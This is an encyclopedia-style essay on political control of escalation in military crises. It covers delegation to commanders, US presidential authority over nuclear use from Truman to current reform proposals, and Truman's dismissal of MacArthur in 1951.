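# Civilian political control over escalation decisions in military crises

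## What political control of escalation means

Political control of escalation is the power of a country's governing leaders to decide, limit or stop military acts that could make a conflict larger. Presidents, prime ministers and party leaders have claimed that power in many of the dangerous crises since 1945, sometimes down to the movements of a single ship. They have also delegated parts of it, usually to commanders. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, argued early in the nineteenth century that fighting tends in principle towards the extreme as each side responds to the other. Systematic study of escalation began in the Cold War, when American and Soviet nuclear arsenals made runaway escalation ruinous. The question of who decides has recently come up again with decision-support systems, software that interprets information or recommends options to a person who formally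 decides.

### Escalation and its thresholds

Escalation is an increase in the intensity of a conflict (vertical escalation) or an expansion of its area, targets or participants (horizontal escalation). Germany escalated vertically when it introduced poison gas in the First World War. Iraq escalated horizontally in 1991 when it fired missiles at Israel, which had no part in the fighting over Kuwait. Many acts do both, so it is rarely useful to argue over which label fits.

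HCSS's *Back to the Brink*, a study from a research institute in The Hague, treats a change in one state's behaviour as escalation when at least one other state considers that it has crossed a threshold. Such thresholds are subjective, and the two sides need not share them. During NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army in 1995, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the campaign's first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Italy, a NATO ally, rejected an American plan to base F-117 stealth fighters on its soil because it thought the aircraft too escalatory. This dismayed American officers, who saw little political difference between a 2,000-pound bomb dropped from an F-117 and the same bomb dropped from an F-16.

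An escalation-sensitive choice is any military act, large or small, that an opponent could read as crossing a limit. The size of an act is thus a poor guide to its importance.

A hypothetical case shows how a tactical act becomes a political one. Two neighbouring countries are in a dispute over an island, and one stations a destroyer nearby. At dawn, a fighter from the other country flies low and straight at the ship. The captain has about a minute to decide. His orders allow him to fire at an aircraft that shows clear hostile intent, and he shoots it down. He sees this as air defence that kept his crew safe. The ministers in the pilot's capital see it as the reply to a private offer to withdraw that they sent the night before, so they mine the strait and ask an ally for bombers. The conflict is now more violent and has a new participant, although the captain's own prime minister chose neither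 outcome and had been drafting an acceptance of the offer.

Inadvertent escalation needs a different remedy from deliberate escalation. A threat may deter an opponent who is considering whether to escalate, but it cannot deter a leader who does not realize there is a decision to make.

### Why leaders want the decision and why officers resist

Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy at Johns Hopkins University, gave the most general reason for political control in PBS NewsHour's *Conversation Supreme Command*. Following Clausewitz, he said that war is about politics, so the politician has to take the widest view of it, and even small details can matter politically. He gave an example from January 1941, when Britain expected a German invasion that spring and its forces had run an exercise in which the imaginary Germans did very well. Winston Churchill wanted to know how many ships and aircraft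 the planners had given the Germans, what losses they had assumed, and where the invaders got their fuel. These details mattered because the war cabinet was about to decide whether to send tanks to North Africa or keep them at home, which depended on how much risk Britain could run.

In a crisis short of war, leaders use military forces to send messages as well as to prepare to fight. Moving a fleet closer to reassure a friendly state may look to the enemy like the start of an attack, and pulling it back to avoid an accident may look like surrender. Leaders who have decided what message to send will therefore want a say in how the fleet moves. They may also know things that its commanders do not. The destroyer captain could not have taken the private offer into account, and a government that briefed every captain on its secret talks would not keep them secret for long.

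Political control also means that the people who decide are answerable to voters. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021), an article that the National Defense University assigns to senior American officers, Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn argue that civilians have a "right to be wrong" because voters choose them and can dismiss them, not because they are wiser. The article also describes a recurring dispute over timing, in which politicians put decisions off to keep the president's options open while officers want a clear decision early so that they can plan. Politicians suspect officers of stalling when they are slow to produce alternatives, and officers think politicians who will not state an objective are gambling with lives.

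The destroyer example illustrates the officers' case just as well. If the fighter really was attacking, a captain who waited for his prime minister would lose the ship. Modern naval combat favours whoever strikes first, so a commander at sea can have strong reasons to shoot when his government has none. He also has the radar track and some feel for how the other side's pilots usually behave, while ministers have a summary that is already out of date.

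Local knowledge can also lead commanders to hold their fire. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Soviet warships practised attacks on the American Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean while American forces were on heightened alert. The American commanders there knew, or assumed, that they were watching an exercise, and did not fire. A leader in Washington who was less familiar with Soviet habits might have found the same reports more threatening.

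### Direct and indirect control

Leaders control escalation directly when they approve or forbid individual military acts, and indirectly when they set rules, missions and limits in advance and let commanders decide within them. *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard 1988) gives the fullest account of how direct and indirect control combine. This Stanford dissertation examines American naval operations in the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. It also covers four peacetime attacks on American ships.

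In practice, control ranges from tight to loose. The tightest form is positive control, in which nothing happens until a superior orders it. Under control by negation, the subordinate announces what he is about to do and does it unless someone forbids it. Monitored delegation is looser still, because the subordinate decides and the superior watches. In the loosest form, the commander cannot communicate with his superiors and is bound only by the instructions he sailed with. American officers prefer monitored delegation, but where they must accept direct control, they prefer control by negation.

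Direct control appeals to worried leaders, and it works tolerably for small, simple operations. In large ones, there is soon more information than anyone can absorb, and leaders tend to focus on a few parts of the operation, which may not be the dangerous ones. Most control is therefore indirect, even in crises, and it has five main tools.

| Tool | What leaders settle in advance | How it can still surprise them |
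|---|---|---|
| Mission orders | The aim, forces, commander and dates of one operation, and which decisions must go up the chain | The aim is vague, or the operation has no clear end |
| Rules of engagement | When, where and against whom forces may use force | A commander misjudges hostile intent |
| Alerts | The readiness of forces, which the United States sets on a five-level scale called DEFCON | Some commanders may raise their own forces' readiness further |
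| Contingency plans | A whole operation, ready to start on a single order | Leaders approve the plan without studying what it involves |
| Standing orders | Routine procedures, written in peacetime | The routine does not suit the crisis |

Rules of engagement matter most for escalation because they govern the decision to shoot when nobody has time to ask permission. American peacetime rules rest on self-defence, which includes firing first at an enemy who has clearly shown that an attack is imminent. Standing rules apply all the time, and leaders can add special rules for a sensitive place or a crisis. A prime minister worried about that fighter could have used special rules a week earlier, for instance to tell captains what they must see before they conclude that an aircraft is hostile.

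In wartime, rules of engagement can keep forces away from a neighbour's territory or a neutral's ships and allow them to fire there only in self-defence, so that the war spreads only if the opponent decides to spread it.

Indirect control can be tight. A leader can write instructions so detailed that the commander has almost nothing left to decide, but they may serve badly when something happens that the leader did not foresee. A plan prepared in advance can also limit the leader's own choices. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, was trying to keep Britain out of the coming war. The army's mobilisation plan required it to cross the Belgian border at once and seize the transport hub of Liège, which would bring Britain's treaty commitment to Belgium into play. Only the army could have told him this. By the time Germany mobilised, the month's most important decision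 about escalation was already part of the plan.

### How decisions slip away from leaders

Bouchard thinks that once leaders delegate control in a crisis, exchanges between the two governments, between their higher military commands, and between the ships and aircraft on the scene run at the same time, and each only partly affects the others. He calls this stratified interaction. He thinks many accounts are wrong to describe a crisis as a single sequence in which one government moves and the other replies. Stratified interaction needs three conditions: leaders have delegated control, the crisis is acute, and the two sides' forces are tightly coupled, meaning that each watches the other closely and reacts to what it sees.

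The trouble starts when the exchange at sea stops serving the strategy in the capital. Bouchard's word for this is decoupling, and he lists seven possible causes:

- poor communications or a poor flow of information
- impaired decision-making among the leaders themselves
- events too fast for consultation
- ambiguous orders
- orders that make no tactical sense
- standing instructions that do not fit the case
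- deliberate disobedience

To find decoupling in a historical case, he requires evidence that at least one of the causes was present and that the commander's decision differed from the one the leaders would have made to support their diplomacy. Historians can fairly disagree about the second condition because it requires a judgement about what the leaders would have done.

Disobedience is one cause of seven, and I think rightly so given the evidence he assembles on lawful surprises.

 

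A commander can follow his orders to the letter and still do something his leaders never expected, as in the case of the destroyer captain. This typically happens because leaders order an operation without understanding everything it permits, and it is especially likely when the mission is open-ended and has no definite objective. Tighter control does not always prevent it, because a leader with a veto can let an act go ahead without understanding what it entails. Other incidents are accidents or unauthorised acts. The opponent may be unable to tell any of the three from a deliberate provocation.

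In these cases, decoupling seldom ended badly. American forces are too large and complicated for a president to run directly, so stratified interaction was the normal pattern, and ships' actions sometimes diverged from their governments' policy. Usually the two came back into line, or the opposing forces separated, because other restraints on escalation were strong. This is only partly reassuring. None of the four crises became a war between the United States and its opponent, so they cannot show what happens when those restraints fail. The evidence also concerns a single navy with a long tradition of letting captains act on their own judgment.

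### Huntington, Cohen and Feaver

Arguments about how far civilian leaders should involve themselves in military decisions usually begin with Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington proposed that civilians decide whom to fight and when, how much to spend and which weapons to buy, while officers decide how to fight and, in return for that autonomy, willingly accept civilian direction. *Fighting Men*, a review of Cohen's work in The National Interest, quotes Cohen's summary of the reasoning, which is that the best civilian control makes soldiers more professional by keeping them out of politics and giving them the freest possible hand in military matters. Military schools in the United States still teach this as the normal arrangement, and it appeals to officers because of the autonomy it gives them.

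Escalation is hard to fit into Huntington's division between military and civilian matters. He would class a shot at an aircraft as tactics and the risk of war over an island as policy, but the destroyer captain dealt with both by firing one missile. According to Feaver (2015), in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations*, even James Golby, a sympathetic reviser of Huntington who has tried to restore a line between military and civilian expertise, places the management of escalation where the two overlap. Feaver doubts that any fixed line can hold as weapons and doctrines change. He thinks civilians decide case by case where the line falls and are not bound by their earlier decisions.

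Cohen objects to Huntington on historical grounds. His book *Supreme Command* (2002) follows Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all interfered constantly without dictating, and all won. The Claremont Review of Books describes what Cohen calls the "unequal dialogue", in which both sides argue bluntly, the leader keeps and even promotes officers who disagree with him, and nobody doubts that the leader has the last word.

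His best evidence may be a dispute over whether British bombers should drop strips of foil to confuse German radar. Bomber commanders wanted to use them, but the officers in charge of Britain's own air defence objected that the Germans would learn the trick and use it over British cities. Both were right, and the question went up to Churchill. Civilian leaders can't simply defer to the military when officers disagree among themselves, as they did here about how the enemy would respond.

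The weakness of Cohen's argument is its choice of cases. When Margaret Warner suggested to him on PBS NewsHour that he had hand-picked brilliant men, he replied that the job mostly takes seriousness and relentless common sense, and that Lincoln had almost no military background. This only partly answers the objection, because four successes do not show how often a less able leader who asks the same questions makes things worse.

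Feaver treats civilian control as a principal-agent problem, in which a civilian leader (the principal) needs an officer (the agent) to pursue the leader's aims but cannot see everything the officer does. In *Armed Servants*, Feaver (2005) argues that officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that the agent either works, doing what the principal wants, or shirks, and the principal decides how intrusively to monitor. The more burdensome the monitoring, the less of it the principal is likely to do. Feaver also criticises Huntington on historical grounds, arguing that American civilians never adopted the hands-off method during the Cold War and the United States prevailed anyway.

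Punishment is the less studied half of the theory. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) ask when civilians impose it. They start from two cases of insubordination that are hardly in doubt, including General Douglas MacArthur's in the Korean War.

Feaver's account fits a commander who wants something different from what his leaders want. It is less useful for explaining the captain who obeys. The threat of punishment could not have deterred him, since he did nothing wrong, and a minister watching the radar picture live would have had the same minute to decide. Better instructions might have helped. Leaders can lose control when a commander shirks, or when he follows his orders and still does something they did not expect, and those who guard against one can remain exposed to the other.

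### Civilian control and political control

Most of this literature is about civilian control, the authority of civilians over soldiers. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver 2025) describes the central problem as how to have armed forces strong enough to protect a state and obedient enough not to threaten it. The extreme failure is a coup, which the United States has never had. Yet Feaver and Kohn observe that almost every secretary of defense since the 1940s has taken office convinced that the military had gained too much influence under his predecessor.

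Political control, as distinct from civilian control, is the power of whoever governs, elected or not, civilian or military, to decide, limit or stop military action. A general who has made himself president has ended civilian control, but he still has to worry about a colonel on the border who might start a war he does not want. A government can also lose political control while civilian control remains intact. The destroyer in the invented case served a civilian government that no officer meant to defy, yet that government lost control of the crisis in about a minute.

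Four questions apply to any historical case, whether it concerns the custody of atomic bombs or an air campaign along a Himalayan ceasefire line. Which decisions did the leaders reserve for themselves, and which did they leave to others? How did they keep control of the decisions they reserved, for example by vetoing single acts, setting written rules or keeping physical possession of the weapon? What happened outside their control, through disobedience, accident or orders that allowed more than they knew? And what delays, dangers to the forces and lost military opportunities did their control cause?

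## Who may release American nuclear weapons

American presidents have reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves since 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had told the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President."

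Harry Truman had exercised no such control over the first two bombs. Groves drafted the order to drop them, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, approved it. Truman signed nothing, and Groves later described Truman's part as a decision not to upset existing plans. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, connects the change with Japan's surrender offer early that morning and with Truman's remark to his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

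### Civilian custody and the dispute of 1948

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the bombs away from the army and set up the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians appointed by the president, to make and store nuclear weapons. The Act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but it did not specify who could order an attack. Custody, meaning physical possession of the weapons or their cores, still gave the president control in practice, because the armed forces could not use a bomb they did not have, as The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains. In *Guarding the guardians*, Feaver calls this kind of close civilian control "assertive control".

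The armed forces challenged the arrangement after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, thought atomic war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and wanted the military to hold the weapons. Truman told him on 15 July that he did not intend to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one. Six days later, the two sides presented their cases to the president in a 15-minute meeting.

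Forrestal's diary entry, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), gives the military's two main arguments, that whoever would have to deliver the bomb should hold it and become familiar with it, and that a single command should have authority over it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, answered that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because its use would have the widest diplomatic consequences, and that the commission was better placed to inspect and improve the stockpile. According to his own diary, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), Lilienthal also argued that Truman could order a transfer whenever he judged an emergency required one. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was going on weapons, and that this made no sense if nobody was going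 to use them. Lilienthal thought this could hardly have reassured a president who was wondering whether to trust the military with the bomb.

President Truman kept the nuclear stockpile in civilian hands. He told a meeting, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," and said that it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. He defended his choice in a public statement of 24 July (Truman Library, 1948).

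Forrestal's point about familiarity was reasonable, but in 1948 civilian custody would hardly have slowed an atomic attack. Collecting a bomb from the commission would have taken a few hours, while the head of Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would have carried out the attack, said that year that getting a single bomber into the air could take up to five days.

The government still had no written rule on who could order an attack, though Royall had asked for one in May 1948. He thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might use the bomb on their own initiative. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. In September the National Security Council left the decision to the president in a paper called NSC-30. In November 1950 the White House announced that, "by law", only the president could authorise use of the bomb.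 That was wrong, according to The President and the Bomb. The rule rested on directives, and the argument that it follows from the president's role as commander-in-chief came later.

Truman also refused to share the decision with allies. A wartime agreement had required British consent before the United States used the bomb against a third country, but it had lapsed by 1948. In December 1950 Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington seeking a new written promise of consultation, but received only a statement that Truman wanted to keep him informed. Dwight Eisenhower later agreed to consult the British as far as circumstances allowed.

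### From custody to orders

Truman gave the armed forces only nine complete weapons, which went to Guam from April 1951 during the Korean War. In September 1952 he approved a paper setting out a broader principle, that the Department of Defense should hold the weapons stationed overseas and as many at home as it needed to be ready. Under the paper, possessing the weapons gave the department no right to use them. The president would authorise the secretary of defense, who would pass the order down.

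Eisenhower's administration transferred most of the stockpile from civilian to military custody. When he left office in January 1961, the United States had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons, and the armed forces held about 90 per cent of them. The transfer was partly a response to how quickly a war might begin. In the late 1940s, Strategic Air Command had planned on 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. By 1957 it had cut this to two hours, so collecting weapons from a civilian vault would have caused a serious delay.

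The other reason was the design of the bombs. In early weapons, technicians could store the nuclear core separately and insert it before use, so the military could train with the casing while civilians kept the core. In the newer sealed-pit weapons, the core stayed inside permanently, so whoever held the weapon had a complete bomb. Until locks arrived in the 1960s, an officer who had one could physically set it off, and the only safeguard was the rule that he must wait for an order.

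That rule also had a weakness, because the order to release the weapons might never come if a Soviet attack killed the president or cut off his communications.

### Eisenhower's permission in advance

Eisenhower dealt with this through pre-delegation, which gave subordinates permission in advance to act under stated conditions. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, he asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and whether that commander would not use every weapon he had. The next month, a new sentence in the council's policy paper, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (in *The President and the Bomb*), allowed the president to authorise nuclear use ahead of time. In April he let air-defence forces fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking the United States.

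Wider permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons took three more years. Eisenhower signed a general authorisation on 22 May 1957, and officials then drafted detailed instructions, which he approved in late 1959. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reconstructs the system from declassified papers, parts of which remain secret.

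The permission went to a handful of the most senior officers, among them the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. One of them could act only if he had no time or no means to reach higher authority, and only against an attack of one of these kinds:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
- missiles, bombers or fighters attacking a major American force
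- a major assault by Soviet or Chinese forces on foreign territory that major American forces occupied
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

A commander who had decided to act faced further limits. A February 1957 draft in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* allowed him to use only the necessary size and number of weapons, against only the necessary military targets, and required him to report to the president at once. His authority ended as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* also required the head of Strategic Air Command to confirm by an approved procedure that a nuclear attack on the United States had really happened. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to respect agreements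 with countries that hosted American forces and to warn his bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets.

Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. In June 1958 he objected that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", although he conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. He had his deputy secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, meet the commanders to make sure they all understood the instructions the same way. This indirect control was careful, but it left a large gap. Burr points out that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If the Soviet bloc's armies had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have started a nuclear war without violating his orders.

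Eisenhower worried about accidents, but he accepted pre-delegation because he trusted his commanders and did not think Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction. Like Truman, he feared that an officer would use the bomb too soon, so he tightened the drafts. But he also feared that nobody would have the right to respond to an attack. The more completely he kept the decision to himself, the more an enemy could gain by killing him. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, to deal with the same problem.

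Eisenhower gave his generals a conditional right to start using nuclear weapons, although he would not give the British prime minister a veto. This pre-delegation cannot have done much to deter a strike on Washington, because the government kept it secret. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies would hear of the instructions anyway and demand limits on American weapons, or even expel American forces.

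### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

Ten days after John F. Kennedy took office, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy nevertheless left in force the instructions that allowed this.

Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version, code-named Furtherance, in March 1964 and understood it to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. In notes of a briefing that month, the decision passed from the president to the vice president and then to the secretary of defense (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). The United States had no vice president at the time, and the speaker of the House was next in line by law, so the plan was vague about who would replace a missing president.

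The National Security Archive (2018) describes the 1964 instructions as covering a surprise attack in which nuclear explosions on American soil had been confirmed and nobody could reach the president or his successors. Commanders could then launch an all-out attack on every ally of Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia, including those that had taken no part in the surprise attack.

Johnson narrowed commanders' permission to use nuclear weapons in October 1968, on the unanimous advice of his civilian and military advisers. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records their discussion. Commanders would no longer have to strike both the Soviet Union and China, and they could make a limited response, since the attack might be small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, whereas the existing plan called for nuclear ones. Walt Rostow,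 by then the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The mention of conventional attack is hard to reconcile with the Archive's account of the 1964 conditions, and Burr is unsure which plan the advisers had in mind. Johnson kept the permission in its narrower form, and the new papers set out how a commander's authority would pass to someone else if he too was unavailable.

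Historians disagree about whether and how pre-delegation ended. Knight-Boyle thinks presidents cut it back until nothing was left, and dates the last formal case to 1992, when the head of North American air defence lost his authority to use low-yield weapons. But unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that some elements survived (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*), and Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not settle the matter. Burr's caution seems safer, because the first instructions stayed secret for over two decades.

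### Locks on the weapons

The other way to control a bomb in military hands was a permissive action link, a coded lock in the arming system that prevents a nuclear explosion unless someone enters the right code. Kennedy ordered the first ones in June 1962 for American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, some of which allied forces would have carried into battle. Higher headquarters hold the codes and can send them with the order to fire.

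The code lock restored much of the control Truman had gained by keeping the cores in civilian storage. A weapon could sit ready at a forward base while the code that armed it was held elsewhere and could be sent in seconds. But a lock also revives the problem that pre-delegation was meant to solve, because a general who has advance permission but no code cannot use the weapon. A government that wants both locks and pre-delegation therefore has to decide who else should hold the codes and how far from Washington.

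Missile submarines remained exempt the longest. They may lose contact with shore for long periods, and the navy valued their ability to retaliate after other forces had been destroyed. Knight-Boyle finds that crews were technically able to launch without word from the national leadership until 1997, when the Department of Defense finished fitting a coded control device for all submarine-launched missiles. For 35 years after Kennedy's order, the safeguards against an unauthorised launch at sea were discipline and the need for several officers to cooperate.

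### Sole authority today

The president alone can order nuclear use and needs nobody's agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in January, describes a command network of perhaps 250 systems that supports the president in exercising this authority. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, published in the spring, gave the same account of current policy.

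Feaver separates cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the first, satellites detect missiles heading for the United States and officers bring the president into an emergency conference, where he would have less than ten minutes to decide. An aide is always nearby with a briefcase of prepared strike options. The president picks one, or none, and proves his identity with a code from a card. A command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon, then sends out the separate codes that unlock the weapons, in an encrypted order of about 150 characters. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after crews receive the order and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall either.

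In the second case there is no time pressure. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked why the president was raising the subject, and that officers must refuse an illegal order. This offers some protection, but only a few senior officers could judge whether an order is legal. Missile crews do not know why the order was given, and two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch all 50 of its missiles. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, is not very worried about a president who becomes irrational when there is no crisis. He sees much less protection against one who behaves erratically in a war, when an order is easier to justify legally.

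Officials who had no power to stop a nuclear launch have twice tried to add their own check on the president's orders. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Richard Nixon ordered a launch. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked to be told of any launch order.

### Proposals for reform

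The Council on Foreign Relations observes that earlier reforms guarded against rogue commanders and mistakes by crews, while current ones aim to prevent an unwise first strike. Congress now worries about the president, whom Truman's rule put in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The most direct proposal is a bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025. It would forbid a nuclear first strike without the approval of Congress, on the ground that such a strike is plainly an act of war. Knight-Boyle objects that the bill does not deal with a president already fighting a war, and that presidents often use force without asking Congress. The bill may also be unconstitutional, a question the Congressional Research Service treated as unresolved, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More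 from CRS*.

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would instead require the secretary of defense to certify that an order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. Representative Scott Peters introduced a similar bill in May 2025 that relies on the secretary of defense alone. Certification would spare officers from having to disobey the president on their own legal judgement. Knight-Boyle objects that it would in practice give unelected officials a veto, and that disputes over what counts as an attack could cause delay and weaken deterrence. Her concern about delay is the weaker objection because the requirement would apply only when the president starts the conversation himself, and by her own account he then faces no deadline.

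Requiring a second official to agree to every launch would let an enemy block an American launch by killing either of two people. Eisenhower delegated launch authority in advance because he feared this kind of attack. The second official would also probably be someone the president had appointed.

Other reformers would leave the president's authority alone and give him longer to think. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and Tom Collina want land-based missiles taken off high alert and an end to plans for launching on warning. They argue that retaliation need not be immediate to deter. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after a shutdown, and that in a crisis both sides would race to get their missiles back on alert, and the winner would be tempted to strike first. Feaver would use missile defences to give the president more time, but these are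 expensive, and an opponent can respond by building more missiles.

Knight-Boyle concludes that the president's sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating them would end the risk. She doubts that Congress would pass a reform and thinks no president is likely to limit his own power. Eisenhower shared his authority only with officers who would act when he could not be reached, and he gave no one the power to overrule him.

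## Truman's dismissal of MacArthur, 1951

On 11 April 1951 Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander of the United Nations forces in Korea, after months of argument over whether to carry the war into China. Truman had kept the decision to use atomic bombs for himself, but conventional forces could also widen the war. Between October 1950 and March 1951, from his headquarters in Tokyo, MacArthur sent troops to the Chinese border, ordered the bombing of the bridges across it and threatened China in a press statement.

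### What MacArthur wanted and why Washington refused

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By late October, MacArthur's forces had nearly conquered the North, and a month later a Chinese army drove them back. MacArthur then told Joseph Collins, the army's chief of staff, that if the Chinese attacks continued he wanted air attacks on China and a naval blockade. He also wanted troops from Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which had lost the Chinese civil war and now held little more than Formosa (Taiwan). In July he had said those troops would be "an albatross around our neck", according to the Joint Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel and Watson, 1998).

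MacArthur argued that killing Chinese soldiers in Korea would never end the war while China's power to make war remained untouched. He had some reason to expect agreement. Pearlman's *Truman and MacArthur* (2006) notes that American contingency plans of July 1950 had assumed air and sea attacks on Chinese targets if Beijing intervened.

Truman thought the Cold War would be decided in Europe, and that a larger war in Asia would weaken the American position there. The allies were also reluctant to widen the war. According to a press report in Papers Past, Secretary of State Dean Acheson disclosed in June 1951 that Washington had planned the previous November to let pilots chase enemy aircraft into Manchuria, but dropped the idea because no ally supported it.

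The Joint Chiefs gave their most specific reasons in secret Senate testimony that remained classified until the 1970s. The historian H. W. Brands describes the testimony in Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*. Omar Bradley, their chairman, said that the Soviet Union had 35 divisions in the Far East, about half a million men with supporting troops, and about 85 submarines near Korea. If these forces joined the war, the United States might have trouble supplying its army there or getting it out. Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, said that the Korean War was already using 80 to 85 per cent of America's tactical air capacity, and that even four times as many air groups would be "a drop in the bucket" over China.

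China was also holding back. MacArthur complained that the enemy had a sanctuary beyond the Yalu River, which forms most of the border between Korea and China. But Chinese aircraft had not attacked front-line troops, the port of Pusan or the American bases in Japan. George Marshall, by then secretary of defense, said the Chiefs believed this restraint helped American forces more than bombing China would. American aircraft were parked wing-tip to wing-tip on a small number of airfields. Collins added that when MacArthur first asked to bomb across the border, a corps was about to leave Hungnam in commercial ships that Soviet aircraft and submarines could have attacked. Both men were defending their own decisions, but their testimony is more credible because they were also admitting to weaknesses they badly wanted to hide.

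In January 1951 the Joint Chiefs had themselves listed the measures MacArthur wanted as possible actions against China: a blockade, attacks on the mainland and the use of Nationalist troops. They disagreed with him about when such steps would be worth the risk, and they thought the president should decide.

### The withdrawn message on Formosa

Truman and MacArthur first clashed over Formosa. On 27 June 1950 Truman ordered the navy to prevent a Communist attack on the island and to stop the Nationalists from attacking the mainland. MacArthur visited Chiang at the end of July and praised him publicly. He told Washington that he would move fighter squadrons to the island if it were attacked, and an American diplomat reported the move as already decided. On 4 August Washington reminded him that "no one other than the President" could authorise preventive action against the mainland. MacArthur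 replied that he understood the limits of his authority.

Three weeks later MacArthur sent a message for a veterans' convention that attributed the case against defending Formosa to "appeasement and defeatism". China had just accused the United States of aggression against the island, and the American ambassador to the United Nations was denying any designs on it. Truman ordered MacArthur to withdraw the message, but a magazine had obtained the text early and it appeared in print anyway. The Soviet ambassador quoted it as proof that Washington wanted a base on Formosa.

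Truman considered giving Bradley the command in Korea and leaving MacArthur only the occupation of Japan. He decided against it because it would look like a demotion.

### The advance to the Yalu

In September, MacArthur's landing at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, turned the war around and made him very hard to contradict. Washington then decided to continue past the 38th parallel, the pre-war boundary, and conquer the North. The Chiefs' directive of 27 September let MacArthur cross the parallel but allowed only South Korean troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders. Two days later, Marshall told him not to feel hampered in moving north. In October, in a message quoted in the Truman Library Institute's *This Day in History* (2016), the Chiefs ordered him to get authorisation before taking any military action against Chinese territory.

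Truman met MacArthur for the first time on 15 October, at Wake Island in the Pacific, and asked him how likely Chinese or Soviet intervention was. "Very little," MacArthur said. Pearlman thinks Truman should have relied on his intelligence agencies and diplomats to judge Communist leaders. When Dean Rusk, a State Department official, tried to raise the possibility of Chinese intervention, Truman passed him a note saying he wanted to leave before he got into trouble.

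Later that month MacArthur ordered all his forces, including Americans, to the border. Korean War Online's *The Relief of MacArthur*, a copy of a chapter from the army's official history, says that he ignored his instructions, while Schnabel and Watson call the order a strained interpretation of them. The Joint Chiefs had misgivings but did not take them to the president.

On 6 November 1950 MacArthur ordered his aircraft to bomb the Yalu bridges without telling the Joint Chiefs of Staff, although he had standing orders to keep well clear of the Chinese border. Officials in Washington were alarmed but then authorised the bombing. Two days later the Chiefs suggested that his mission might have to change because Chinese troops were appearing in Korea. He protested, and they left it unchanged. On 24 November he began what he expected to be the final offensive, and the main Chinese attack came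 the next day.

Pearlman calls these two months a "de facto abdication" by the president. The term fits how Truman and the Chiefs let each step pass, but understates how much of the advance they had ordered themselves. The confusion lasted into the following May, when someone at a National Security Council meeting said the United States had never made unifying Korea a military objective. Collins answered that MacArthur had nevertheless been under orders to clear the Communist forces from the whole country.

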